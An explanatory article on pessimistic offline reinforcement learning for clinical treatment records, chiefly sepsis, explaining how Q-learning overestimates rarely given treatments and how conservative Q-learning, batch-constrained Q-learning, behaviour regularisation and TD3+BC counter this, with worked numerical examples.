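# Pessimistic offline reinforcement learning on clinical treatment records

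## What is learned from treatment records, and why can the best-looking treatment be a mistake?

Offline reinforcement learning is a set of methods for learning to make a series of decisions from a fixed set of past records, with no new trials. In medicine, the records come from patients whom clinicians have already treated. The result is a policy, a rule that gives a treatment, or a probability for each available treatment, for every state a patient may be in. Researchers have applied these methods to mechanical ventilation, schizophrenia and, in many studies, sepsis.

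Sepsis is an infection that has led to life-threatening organ failure. Besides antibiotics, clinicians give intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels, but they disagree about how much of each a patient needs. Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues (2017) therefore chose reinforcement learning in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*. Supervised learning needs examples labeled with the right answer, and nobody can label a sepsis chart with the right dose. Reinforcement learning can instead use the chart's record of whether the patient lived.

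### One patient, three decisions

An invented patient makes the terms easier to follow. A woman of 64 reaches intensive care with pneumonia and develops sepsis. A researcher later divides her chart into four-hour windows. In the first window, her blood pressure is low and her lactate, which rises when tissues run short of oxygen, is high. Her doctors give 700 mL of fluid and no vasopressor. Four hours later, her blood pressure has barely changed, so they reduce the fluid to 300 mL and start a moderate dose of noradrenaline, a vasopressor. In the third window, her blood pressure recovers and they taper both. She leaves hospital alive.

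Her *state* in a window is the information the method uses to describe her: age, vital signs, laboratory values, and the treatment she has received so far. The *treatment* (called an "action" in the technical literature) is the pair of doses. The *reward* is a number that scores what happened. In the simplest version, it is 0 in every window except the last, where it is 100 if the patient survives. The *behaviour policy* is the treatment pattern of the clinicians who produced the records. It is probabilistic, since of a hundred patients in her second state, perhaps sixty received noradrenaline and forty did not.

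The *Q-value* of a treatment in a state is the expected total future reward of giving that treatment now and following a given policy afterwards. With a reward of 100 for survival, a Q-value of 85 means roughly an 85% chance of living. Q-learning, from which most methods in this field descend, starts with arbitrary Q-values and goes through the records again and again, correcting one value at a time:

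$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right)$$

Here *s* is the patient's state, *a* the treatment she received, *r* the reward in that window and *s′* her state in the next window. The discount factor γ, usually just below 1, makes later rewards count slightly less. The bracket on the right is the target, and α sets how far each update moves the Q-value toward it. The "max" is the highest Q-value among all treatments available in the next state, regardless of which one the doctors gave.

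Suppose the woman's treatment in her second window has a Q-value of 80, and the best-looking treatment in her third state has a Q-value of 90. The reward is 0, so with γ at 0.99 the target is 89.1, and with α at 0.1 the estimate moves from 80 to about 80.9. Survival affects the reward only in the last window, but repeated updates carry its effect back one window at a time, until the Q-value of the first bag of fluid reflects it too. Once the Q-values settle, the learned policy is to give the treatment with the highest Q-value in each state.

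A table of Q-values works only if many patients share a state. When the state is a list of dozens of measurements, no two patients match, so researchers train a neural network to output the Q-values instead. This method, called deep Q-learning, adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the squared difference between its output and the target.

### The standard sepsis task

Nearly all the sepsis studies use a setup that comes from Raghu and colleagues and from the AI Clinician, a system that the same circle of researchers published in 2018. In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues built the system from MIMIC-III, a public, de-identified database of intensive-care patients at one Boston hospital. The records run from 24 hours before the estimated onset of sepsis to 48 hours after it and are divided into 4-hour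 windows, which gives at most 18 decisions per patient. Each of the two drugs has five dose levels, including zero, so each decision is a choice among 25 treatments.

Eleven of the thirteen studies of the problem listed in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2025) used 4-hour windows. This length was a compromise between how often the hospital recorded data and how fast patients change, and critics consider it too coarse. Other parts of the setup have changed between the two founding papers and Sun and Tang's version.

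| | Raghu and colleagues | Komorowski and colleagues | Sun and Tang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records | 17,898 patients | 17,083 admissions | 18,377 stays |
| State | 48 measurements | one of 750 clusters of similar patients | 128 numbers that summarise the history so far |
| Dose levels above zero | quartiles of the doses given | quartiles of the doses given | ranges with clinical meaning |
| Final reward | +15 for survival, −15 for death | +100 for survival, −100 for death | +100 for survival, 0 for death |
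| Reward on the way | penalties for rising lactate and for high or rising organ-failure scores | none | none |

The AI Clinician's designers counted how often each treatment in each of the 750 states led to each next state, then solved for the treatment with the highest expected return in every state. This takes the same maximum over treatments as Q-learning, but without updating record by record. The resulting policy gave more vasopressor and less fluid than the clinicians had, and the designers reported a higher estimated value for it than for the clinicians' decisions. In the designers' reply to critics, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), Komorowski, Celi and colleagues called the system nowhere near ready for use as a medical device.

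The reply gives an average of about 14 windows per patient, so the seventeen thousand admissions contain about 246,000 windows. Spread evenly over 750 states and 25 treatments, that would be about 330 windows per state and about 13 for each pair of state and treatment. But in each state, clinicians choose a few treatments most of the time and many others hardly ever, and the problems start with these rarely chosen treatments.

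### Ten equal treatments

Suppose that patients in some state can receive any of ten treatments, that 80% of patients survive under each, and that clinicians have given each one to five patients. For any single treatment, the chance that all five patients survived is 0.8 to the fifth power, or 33%. The chance that none of the ten treatments has a perfect record is 0.67 to the tenth power, or about 2%. So there is a 98% chance that at least one does, and a method that ranks treatments by observed survival will then pick one with a perfect record. On average, the treatment it picks has an observed survival rate of 99.6%, but the next patient who receives it still has an 80% chance of surviving.

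Each of the ten estimates is unbiased on its own, but choosing the highest introduces an upward bias. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*, a paper in decision analysis, where the chosen option regularly does worse than estimated because of it. Their simplest example, reproduced in the online article *Optimizer's curse*, has three options that are all worth exactly zero, with estimates that scatter around zero with a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85. In general, the expected value of a maximum is at least as large as the maximum of the expected values. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which studies the same error in randomised experiments, derives this from Jensen's inequality, a standard result about averages of curved functions.

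More data shrink the error slowly. With fifty patients for each treatment instead of five, the best-looking of the ten would still show about 88% survival on average, eight points too high. The expected error also falls as the options' true values move apart, as Smith and Winkler (2007) confirmed in a correction to some of their figures. This offers little reassurance in sepsis, where decades of argument over doses suggest that the differences between reasonable doses may be small.

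If all ten treatments really are equal, mistaking one for the best does patients no harm. The same mistake can cause deaths when some treatments have much longer records than others. Suppose clinicians also gave an eleventh treatment to 500 patients, and its true survival rate is 85%. Its observed survival will be close to 85% and practically never 100%, because its record is long enough to include some deaths. At least one of the ten rare treatments will still have a perfect record 98% of the time, and will therefore rank above the eleventh. Choosing the top-ranked treatment then lowers every later patient's chance of survival by five percentage points.

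Such errors can also arise without small samples. A model that assumes the wrong shape for the link between dose and outcome can be accurate for most patients but badly off at doses that few received, and the search for the best dose tends to select those doses. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which treatments were assigned at random, the model is accurate and well calibrated on the historical data, and the analyst keeps separate data for checking. The predicted outcome of the chosen treatment is still close to the best achievable one, while its real outcome is zero. The example is stylised, but according to the paper, the search for the best treatment naturally exploits errors where data are thin, even when the model is an ordinary linear regression with many variables. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization*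 (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2025) is motivated by the practical consequence that the improvements predicted for a learned treatment policy often fail to appear in later evaluation.

### How the error travels backwards

All this concerns a single choice. In Q-learning the same maximum sits inside every update, so the error feeds on itself.

Suppose that in the woman's third window, the usual treatment has a Q-value of 85, based on hundreds of patients, and another treatment has a Q-value near 100 because all three patients who received it lived. The update for the second window uses the higher value, so its target is about 99 instead of the 84 that the usual treatment would have given. The treatment in the second window then gets credit for a follow-up that may be no better than any other, and its own inflated value is included in the maximum used to update the first window. This can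 happen even if no doctor ever gave those two treatments in sequence.

Smith and Winkler's example of three worthless options can be extended to 18 decisions in a row, each among three treatments worth nothing, with fresh errors of the same size at every step and no discounting. Taking the maximum at each step adds 0.85 to the value carried back from the step after it. By the first decision, the policy's estimated value is about 15, although its true value is zero. This total is only an illustration, because real errors are neither independent nor equal in size, and a survival probability cannot exceed 100% if the method enforces that limit, but the error is still upward.

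Neural networks add a more serious source of error than chance in small samples, because a network outputs a Q-value for every treatment in every state, including combinations that never occur in the records. For those combinations, the value is a guess from more or less similar cases. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) introduced the term extrapolation error for errors in the Q-values of state and treatment pairs that the data hardly contain. These errors arise when the records contain no similar cases, or so few that chance distorts the estimated outcome of a treatment. They can remain even with adequate data, because training weights each case by how often it occurs and so fits common cases closely and rare ones loosely. Extrapolation error can make a Q-value too low or too high. Values that are too low do little harm, since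 the algorithm picks the treatment with the highest Q-value, but values that are too high get picked and are then used to calculate the Q-values of earlier decisions.

In 2017, Raghu and colleagues used a double deep Q-network, a standard remedy for the tendency of Q-values to come out too high. One network picks the best treatment in the next state and a second supplies that treatment's value, so a random error in the first does not automatically count twice. But the second network is an older copy of the first, and both learn from the same charts, so if three patients do well by luck after a treatment, both networks will overestimate its value.

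### Why trial and error would help

Reinforcement learning succeeded in games and robotics with this same maximum. The overestimate is often useful there. A program that overrates an untried move will try it, get a poor result and lower the value. Fujimoto and colleagues point out that overrating the unknown can even serve as a way of exploring. With a fixed set of records, the program can't try the move, so the error is never corrected.

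To isolate the effect of this missing step, they trained two copies of a standard algorithm side by side to control a simulated one-legged robot. Only one copy moved the robot, but both learned from the data it produced. The copy that never acted did much worse in every trial. In another test, the algorithm was trained on a million steps from a trained expert. It soon began choosing actions the expert would not have taken, its value estimates grew without bound, and it failed to learn the task. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) reported similar results on Atari games, where existing algorithms performed worse than the policy that had produced their data.

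A hospital could in principle test the perfect-looking treatment in the same way, by giving it to more patients. If the true survival rate is 80%, the chance that the next twenty patients all survive is about 1%. But offline learning is meant to avoid giving twenty people a treatment to check a computed value. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) says the key difference between learning from health records and learning in a simulator is the lack of exploration during training. It adds that the records cover only a limited part of the possible combinations of state and treatment.

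This failure has occurred in research on sepsis treatment. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, used data on 19,275 patients from MIMIC-III and the usual 25 treatments. Their learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients, which makes little clinical sense. Nearly all such patients in the data received aggressive treatment and many died, so there was ample evidence for giving aggressive treatment a low value. Almost none went untreated, so the records could not correct an overestimate of the value of minimal treatment. Raghu and colleagues had earlier found a milder version of the problem, in which their policy differed from the physicians' for patients with the highest organ-failure scores. They attributed this to the small number of data points and advised against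 relying on the policy for those patients.

Gottesman and colleagues also show how unrealistic estimated values can be. In their version of the task, with rewards of 100 for survival and −100 for death, the clinicians' mortality of 21% corresponds to a value of about 30, and a policy under which every patient survived would score about 50 if stays kept their usual length. Under the model they built from the training data, the learned policy scored about 70, which implies that nobody would die and that patients would also leave much sooner. The paper does not separate the causes of this high estimate, but the optimiser's curse should be at its worst when a policy is chosen for its high value in a model and then valued by a model of the same data.

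Some strange recommendations come from too short a list of treatments rather than from thin data. When Gottesman and colleagues let the method control only intubation, and not fluids or vasopressors, it recommended intubation noticeably more often than clinicians did. It had identified patients who needed more care, and intubation was the only treatment it could recommend. The excess disappeared when more treatments were available. Penalizing rare treatments would not necessarily have fixed the problem.

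### Pessimism, and the copy it has to beat

A pessimistic method lowers a treatment's estimated value, or rules the treatment out, when the records offer little support for the estimate. It then chooses the best remaining treatment, so a treatment can't be chosen on the basis of a few good outcomes alone. Methods differ in how they measure support and what they do when it is lacking. Conservative Q-learning, for instance, adds a penalty during training that lowers the Q-values of rare treatments relative to common ones.

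The AI Clinician already contained a simple form of this. Its designers left out transitions that occurred fewer than five times and let the system choose only among treatments that clinicians had given fairly often. In their 2019 reply, Komorowski and colleagues reported that clinicians had given the recommended treatment more than 5% of the time in 513 of the 750 states. In a state of average size, 5% is about 16 windows. The recommendation had even less support in the other 237 states, and the five-survivors example suggests how little can be concluded from a dozen or so cases. A cut-off of this kind removes the pairs with the least data but doesn't adjust the remaining estimates for their uncertainty.

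A pessimistic method will pass over a rare treatment even if it is better, and no later experience will correct the mistake. Gottesman and colleagues accept this drawback. They advise researchers to stay with decisions for which there are enough data and not to expect to find a superb policy that no clinician ever tried, because the records can only show which of the clinicians' decisions worked best. This advice is hard to fault for a system that nobody may test freely, but it limits how large a benefit anyone should expect.

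A much simpler way to stay near what clinicians did is to copy them. Behaviour cloning ignores the rewards and trains a classifier to predict the treatment a patient received from her state. For each state, Sun and Tang found the most similar states in the data and used each of the 25 treatments' share among them as its probability. They measured the result by AUROC, on which guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. With 4-hour windows, their classifier scored 0.95 over all decisions pooled together and 0.81 when each treatment counted equally. The gap is partly because a few treatments make up most of the data, which raises the pooled score.

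Cloning avoids the optimiser's curse because it doesn't estimate Q-values or choose the treatment with the highest one. It may do slightly better than the average clinician, since following the majority in each state leaves out individual lapses. But it cannot determine which of two common treatments saves more patients, because it doesn't use survival data. The reason to use offline reinforcement learning is to determine this, but the more pessimistic a method is, the closer its policy comes to the clone's. A pessimistic method can beat plain Q-learning just by avoiding an error that cloning never makes, so it has to beat the clone to show that it has learned something from the outcomes.

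## How does conservative Q-learning mark down treatments that clinicians rarely gave?

Conservative Q-learning, or CQL, keeps ordinary deep Q-learning and adds one term to the quantity that training minimises. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, developed it on simulated robots and video games, where it took about 20 extra lines of code. For a fixed list of treatments, such as the 25 dose pairs in sepsis, the loss is

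$$L(Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\left(Q(s,a) - y\right)^2\right] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sum_{a'} e^{Q(s,a')} - Q(s,a)\right]$$

𝔼 means an average over all recorded windows, *s* is the patient's state and *a* is the treatment she received. The target *y* is the same as before, and the gap between it and the Q-value is the Bellman error, so the first term is ordinary Q-learning. In the second term, α is the weight of the penalty, not the step size it stood for in the earlier update rule.

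The sum inside the penalty runs over every treatment on the list, including those the patient did not receive. Its logarithm, the "log-sum-exp", behaves like a smooth maximum. For Q-values of 80 and 90, it is barely above 90. The penalty is this value minus the Q-value of the recorded treatment. It is close to zero when the doctors gave the treatment with clearly the highest Q-value, and large when some other treatment looks much better. Training can shrink the penalty by lowering the Q-value of the treatment that looks best or by raising the Q-value of the recorded one.

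### Two treatments with equal estimates

In an example with 100 patients in the same state, clinicians gave 95 a common treatment and five a rare one, and both treatments have a target of 80 on the scale where survival is worth 100. The penalty uses softmax probabilities, which turn Q-values into shares. Each treatment's share is *e* to the power of its Q-value, divided by the sum of that quantity over all treatments. When the two Q-values are equal, each share is one half.

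In each of the 95 charts with the common treatment, the penalty's gradient pushes the common treatment's Q-value up and the rare one's down, both with strength 0.5α. In the other five charts, the directions are reversed. Averaged over all 100 charts, the penalty pushes the common treatment's Q-value up and the rare one's down with strength 0.45α.

The pushes are equal, but the resistance is not. The squared error pulls a Q-value back toward its target only in charts that contain that treatment, so at the same distance from the target the pull is 19 times weaker for the rare one. Each Q-value settles where push and pull balance:

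$$Q(s,a) = y - \alpha\left(\frac{p(a\mid s)}{b(a\mid s)} - 1\right)$$

Here *p* is the softmax probability and *b* is the behaviour probability, the share of patients in that state to whom clinicians gave the treatment. If *p* stayed at one half, the rare treatment would lose 9α and the common one would gain 0.47α. But *p* falls along with the rare treatment's Q-value, so the reduction shrinks. With α at 1, the Q-values settle at about 78.2 for the rare treatment and 80.1 for the common one. A policy that picks the highest Q-value now gives the common treatment.

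The "minus 1" comes from the part of the penalty that raises the values of recorded treatments. It adds α to the value of every treatment in the state, which keeps the values from falling overall without changing their order. Kumar and colleagues also tried a version without it, which scored about the same in one of three robot tests and little more than half as much in the other two.

CQL needs no separate model of the behaviour policy, because the charts used in training already reflect how often clinicians gave each treatment. Sampling rare treatments more often would therefore change the penalty too. If clinicians never gave a treatment in some state, no chart from that state raises its Q-value. The value would keep falling in a table, though ever more slowly, while in a neural network only generalisation from similar patients holds it up.

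### How much better must a rare treatment look?

A penalised treatment can still be chosen if its estimate is high enough. With two treatments, the rare one is chosen when its target exceeds the common one's by more than α(0.5/*b* − 0.5/(1 − *b*)), where *b* is the rare treatment's share. This threshold follows exactly from the formula, because both softmax probabilities are one half when the final Q-values are tied. On the 0-to-100 scale, the difference between the targets can be read as percentage points of survival.

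| Share of patients given the rare treatment | Advantage it needs | With α = 0.1 | With α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.9α | 0.2 points | 1.9 points |
| 5% | 9.5α | 0.9 points | 9.5 points |
| 1% | 49.5α | 4.9 points | 49.5 points |

In the third window of the woman with pneumonia, a treatment that all three recipients survived had a value near 100, against 85 for the usual one. If those three were among 300 patients in that state, the rare treatment has a 1% share and an apparent advantage of 15 points. With an α of 0.1, CQL would still rank it first. The usual treatment moves ahead only when α is just over 0.3. At that setting, a treatment with a 5% share would need to save about three more patients in every hundred than the usual one before CQL would choose it.

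The effect of α depends on the reward scale, because the correction is in the same units as the reward. Two medical studies used the same form of loss with α at 0.1. *A Conservative Q-Learning approach for handling distribution shift in sepsis treatment strategies* (Kaushik, Kummetha and colleagues, 2022) used the 25 sepsis treatments and final rewards of +15 and −15. *Liver transplant donor-recipient matching with offline reinforcement learning* (Melehy, Feng and colleagues, 2026) modelled the choice to wait, remove a patient from the waiting list or transplant, with +1 for a successful transplant and −4 for a graft failure. If the two-treatment formula applied exactly to both studies, an option with a 5% share would need an advantage of 0.95 reward units. That is about 3% of the difference in reward between survival and death in the sepsis study, and 19% of the difference between success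 and graft failure in the transplant study. These figures are only a rough guide because both studies also gave intermediate rewards, but the same α can be mild in one study and severe in another.

### What the lower-bound theorem guarantees

Kumar and colleagues prove that, with a large enough α, the estimated value of a policy will not exceed its true value. This value is the average of the Q-values in a state, weighted by how often the policy gives each treatment, so a single Q-value can still be too high. In the example, the common treatment's Q-value ended slightly above 80, which is an overestimate if its true value was 80.

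For this proof, the policy being valued, π, takes the place of the softmax probabilities in the penalty. The average deduction in a state is then α times

$$D(s) = \sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\left(\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{b(a\mid s)} - 1\right) = \sum_a \frac{\left(\pi(a\mid s) - b(a\mid s)\right)^2}{b(a\mid s)}$$

The right-hand form shows that *D* is never negative and is zero only when the policy matches the clinicians' shares exactly. *D* would be 19 for a policy that always gave the treatment with a 5% share, and about 0.05 for one that always gave the treatment with a 95% share.

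The deduction has to outweigh the error that comes from having limited data. The sufficient condition, for every recorded state, is

$$\alpha > \frac{C\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)\sqrt{n(s)}}\cdot\frac{1}{D(s)}$$

where *n(s)* is the number of records in the state, *R*<sub>max</sub> the largest possible size of a reward, and *C* a constant that depends on how variable the data are and how high a probability the guarantee should have. Four times as many records in every state would halve the α required, and with unlimited data any α above zero would do. Since *D* is in the denominator, the policy that follows the common treatment needs an α 361 times as large as the one that follows the rare treatment. It departs so little from practice that the penalty deducts almost nothing, which leaves little to offset chance errors.

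The proof assumes that the states form a table and that every treatment occurs at least once in each state. Clinical records may well break the second assumption when there are 25 treatments and clinicians favour a few in each state. Kumar and colleagues extend the bound to linear models and a simplified account of neural networks, but leave a rigorous analysis of deep networks to later work. When the policy changes during training, as it does in practice, they also require it to change slowly and stay close to the softmax of the Q-values. A policy that always chooses the treatment with the highest Q-value is not guaranteed to meet these conditions.

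A low estimate also does not prove that a policy beats the clinicians. A separate theorem shows that, with high probability, the CQL policy does at least as well as the behaviour policy, to within a margin that depends on the amount of data and on how far the policy departs from practice.

Kumar and colleagues checked the bound on the simulated one-legged robot, where they could run each policy and measure its real return. On three datasets, CQL's estimates were too low by 43, 11 and 7 reward units. The version without the "minus 1" was too low by 151, 23 and 157. A common alternative, which trains several Q-networks and uses the lowest of their estimates, was too high every time, by more than two thousand units at best and trillions at worst. In these tests, the penalty worked as intended in networks that the proof does not cover, though the robot data were dense.

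### The penalty depends on shares, not patient numbers

With α fixed, the correction depends only on the ratio *p/b*, not on the number of patients behind an estimate. Suppose clinicians gave a treatment to 3 of 60 patients in one state and to 3,000 of 60,000 in another. The treatment's share is 5% in both states, so if the estimates are the same, the deduction is too. Yet three patients provide almost no information about survival, while 3,000 are enough to estimate it to within a percentage point or two.

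The opposite case, in which a treatment has a large share of very few records, is more dangerous. If a state contains only three patients and two of them received the same treatment, that treatment has a share of 67%. CQL counts it as common and may even raise its estimated value, although the estimate rests on two people. The theorem's condition uses the number of records only to indicate how large α must be. The sparsest states require a large α, which then applies just as strongly to states with thousands of patients, where the estimates hardly need correcting.

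In an appendix, Kumar and colleagues sketch a remedy that divides the correction by the number of times a treatment occurs in a state instead of by its share. The deduction for the 3,000 patients would then be a thousandth of the deduction for the three. The two medical studies used the standard loss instead. Lower confidence bounds already account for the number of patients.

### A rare treatment can be the right one

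CQL's penalty doesn't depend on why a treatment is rare. Suppose that most patients in a given state need a large volume of fluid, but one in twenty has a weak heart that the fluid would overload. The doctors recognise these patients and give them little fluid. If the state doesn't include the heart condition, all the patients look alike in the data, except that 5% received little fluid. CQL penalises the low-fluid treatment in the same way as if the doctors had withheld fluid from those 5% by mistake.

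Better measurements can remove the problem, because each treatment's share is calculated separately within each state. If the state separates patients with weak hearts from the rest, giving little fluid becomes the common treatment among them, and CQL favours it. How well this works depends on what the researchers record. Kaushik and colleagues described each patient with 48 measurements, but these represent chronic illness mainly as a single summary score, so a weak heart could look much like another long-term disease. Even with a perfect description, a treatment that most doctors wrongly neglect keeps its small share, and only a large enough benefit in the records can overcome the penalty.

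### From Q-learning to a copy of the clinicians

At α = 0, the penalty disappears and CQL becomes plain Q-learning, with all its overestimates. As α grows very large, CQL approaches behaviour cloning. This is because the penalty, the log-sum-exp of the Q-values minus the Q-value of the recorded treatment, equals the negative logarithm of that treatment's softmax probability, which is the standard loss for behaviour cloning. CQL's loss is therefore the Q-learning loss plus α times the cloning loss.

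In the example with equal estimates, the rare treatment's softmax probability settles at 35% when α is 0.1, 14% when α is 1 and 6% when α is 10. As α grows further, the probability approaches 5%, the clinicians' own share. At that limit, outcomes no longer affect the choice, and the treatment with the highest Q-value is the most common one in each state. CQL can improve on the clone only at an intermediate α, and finding that value without trying policies on patients is a separate problem.

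Another theorem in Kumar and colleagues gives the penalty for departing from usual practice. For a policy that always gives one treatment in a state, the penalty is α(1/*b* − 1) per decision, and it accumulates over a patient's stay. With γ at 0.99, a policy that gave a treatment with a 5% share in each of 14 windows would incur a total penalty of about 250α. On the 0-to-100 scale, an α of 0.1 would then lower its estimated value by 25 points. The penalty carries back from later decisions to earlier ones, as the overestimates did, so an α that looks mild for one decision can rule out an unusual course of treatment.

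In the sepsis study, Kaushik and colleagues added the CQL penalty to the network of Raghu and colleagues. Unlike the physicians, the original network rarely recommended high doses of vasopressors for the sickest patients. With the penalty, the recommendations came much closer to the physicians'. The penalty is designed to produce this agreement, and a model trained only to imitate the physicians would have agreed with them too. Kaushik and colleagues did not estimate how patients would fare under the new policy.

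Very large values of α can also make training fail. In some robot experiments, Kumar and colleagues adjusted α automatically to keep the penalty below a chosen limit. In some runs, a strict limit drove α into the millions and Q-values down to around minus one million. With a looser limit, Q-values rose above one million in several tasks learned from human demonstrations.

Later work tries to reduce excess pessimism by changing the target instead of the penalty. Kim and Oh (2026), in *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, calculate targets from several consecutive recorded steps, which draws the values closer to those of the behaviour policy. They claim that their method performs at least as well as that policy, and report that it did better than earlier methods with one-step targets on a benchmark of simulated control tasks.

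## How do other methods keep a policy close to what clinicians did?

CQL lowers the value of a rare treatment but can still choose it. Batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ) excludes rare treatments before it compares Q-values. It estimates the behaviour policy, usually by behaviour cloning, and then chooses the treatment with the highest Q-value among those that clinicians were likely enough to give.

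Fujimoto and colleagues designed BCQ for robots, whose movements vary continuously, like a dose in millilitres. Because the possible doses can't all be listed, a generative model, a network that produces examples resembling its training data, proposes several doses similar to those on record for the patient's state. Another network adjusts each proposal within a narrow range, and BCQ picks the one with the highest Q-value. The method is the same as behaviour cloning if it uses one proposal and no adjustment, and it approaches Q-learning if proposals are unlimited and the range is wide.

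A fixed list of treatments makes things simpler, because a classifier can give the probability of every treatment on it. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* introduced a version for this case, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) writes its rule as

$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_{a\,:\;b(a\mid s)\,\ge\,\tau\,\max_{a'} b(a'\mid s)} Q(s,a)$$

Here *b* is the estimated behaviour probability and τ is a threshold between 0 and 1. A treatment stays on the list if its probability is at least τ times that of the most common treatment.

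### The threshold in one state

Suppose that clinicians chose among four treatments in some state, and that ordinary Q-learning has produced these values:

| Treatment | Behaviour probability | Relative to the commonest | Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid only | 0.60 | 1.00 | 82 |
| Fluid and noradrenaline | 0.25 | 0.42 | 85 |
| Noradrenaline only | 0.10 | 0.17 | 78 |
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.08 | 97 |

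Q-learning would withhold both drugs because a few patients did well without them. With τ at 0.3, the value used in the Atari tests, BCQ considers only treatments that clinicians chose with a probability of at least 0.18. That leaves fluid alone and the combination, and BCQ selects the combination.

At τ = 0, every treatment passes the threshold and BCQ becomes ordinary Q-learning. At τ = 1, the only treatment that passes is fluid alone, so the policy imitates the clinicians' most common choice regardless of outcomes. Any threshold above 0.42 has the same effect in this state.

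BCQ applies the same limit inside the Q-learning update. If a patient enters this state after an earlier decision, the target for that decision is 0.99 × 85, or about 84, instead of 0.99 × 97, or about 96. BCQ therefore never uses the doubtful value of 97 to estimate the values of earlier treatments.

The threshold is relative, so it depends on how much clinicians agree. Where one treatment has a 95% share, any other would need 28.5% to pass, so none can. Where clinicians spread their choices evenly over ten treatments, all ten pass the 3% threshold. If only five patients received each of those ten, BCQ will almost certainly pick one with a perfect record, just as plain Q-learning would. BCQ is therefore most permissive where the records are spread most thinly across treatments. Like CQL, it uses each treatment's share and ignores the number of patients.

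Fujimoto and colleagues prove that a table-based version of BCQ does at least as well as the behaviour policy from every recorded state. The proof requires that a treatment given in a particular state always leads to the same next state, so one record is enough to show what the treatment does there. Patients in the same state can respond differently to the same treatment, so an exact estimate could require unlimited data.

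BCQ beat the other offline methods in all nine Atari games tested. In most of them, however, it only did as well as the program that generated the data would do without its deliberate random moves. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* describes this as closer to "robust imitation" than to true offline reinforcement learning.

### A penalty for leaving usual practice

Behaviour regularisation leaves every treatment available and charges the policy for differing from the clinicians. Wu, Tucker and Nachum (2019), in *Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning*, put several such methods into a common framework called BRAC. One network, the actor, holds the policy, and another, the critic, estimates Q-values. The actor's objective is

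$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,Q(s,a) - \alpha\,D\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s),\,b(\cdot\mid s)\big)\right]$$

*D* is a divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, and α is again the weight of the penalty. A common choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{b(a\mid s)}$$

For a policy that always gives one treatment, the KL penalty is −log *b*, where *b* is that treatment's share. The penalty is 3.0 for a treatment with a 5% share and 4.6 for one with a 1% share. CQL's penalties for the same treatments are 19 and 99, so the KL penalty rises much more slowly as treatments become rarer.

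With fixed Q-values, the best policy gives each treatment a probability proportional to *b* × exp(*Q*/α). In the four-treatment example with α at 10, the probability of fluid alone falls from 60% to 49%, and the probability of withholding both drugs rises from 5% to 18%. With α at 5, withholding both becomes the most probable choice, at 48%. When the penalty is weak, a doubtful estimate can therefore still determine which treatment the policy favors, as it can in CQL when α is small.

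The penalty can apply to the actor alone or also to the critic's targets, where it affects the estimated values of earlier decisions, as CQL's penalty does. Wu and colleagues found that penalising the targets too worked slightly better in most of their tests, which used four simulated robots and five datasets of a million steps for each. Penalties based on the KL divergence and three alternatives gave similar results. Settings such as the learning rate and the penalty weight mattered more. Wu and colleagues chose these settings by running the policies on the simulated robots, which can't be done safely with patients. With smaller datasets, they struggled to find settings that worked consistently.

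BCQ did clearly worse than the KL penalty in these robot tests, but on Atari it beat KL-control, a method with a similar penalty, in every game. KL-control often started well and then failed as its value estimates kept falling. The Atari study did little tuning, while Wu and colleagues searched over settings for each method, so the two results may reflect differences in tuning as much as the difference between thresholds and penalties. A soft penalty does not guarantee stable training. *BRAC+* (2021) shows mathematically that Q-values can diverge under behaviour regularisation, and adds another penalty to the critic to prevent it.

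### Adding a cloning term

TD3+BC achieves a similar effect without estimating the behaviour policy. Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, started from TD3, a standard actor-critic method for continuous actions, and added a behaviour cloning term to the actor's objective:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}\left[w\,Q\big(s,\pi(s)\big) - \big(\pi(s)-a\big)^2\right]$$

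Here π(*s*) is the single dose the policy recommends, *a* is the dose on record, and *w* sets the weight of the Q-value. Even without the cloning term, TD3 uses the lower of two critics' estimates, which reduces overestimation (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026).

Fujimoto and Gu set *w* to 2.5 divided by the average size of the Q-values. Unlike a fixed α in CQL, this setting therefore doesn't depend on the reward scale. On some tasks, results got worse when they replaced 2.5 with 1, which favours imitation, or with 4, which favours the Q-values.

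Over 15 robot datasets, TD3+BC had a total score of 979, against 764 for CQL and 595 for cloning. The comparison somewhat understates CQL's performance, because its published code scored below its reported results. On data from expert policies, TD3+BC gained less than one point over cloning for two of the three robots. It gained far more on several datasets from weaker or mixed policies, so how much a method can improve on cloning depends on how good the recorded decisions were.

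Fujimoto and Gu also found that every offline method they examined, including their own, produced policies whose results varied widely from one trial to the next. Performance could also change sharply depending on when training stopped. A policy with good average results could therefore still do badly for some patients.

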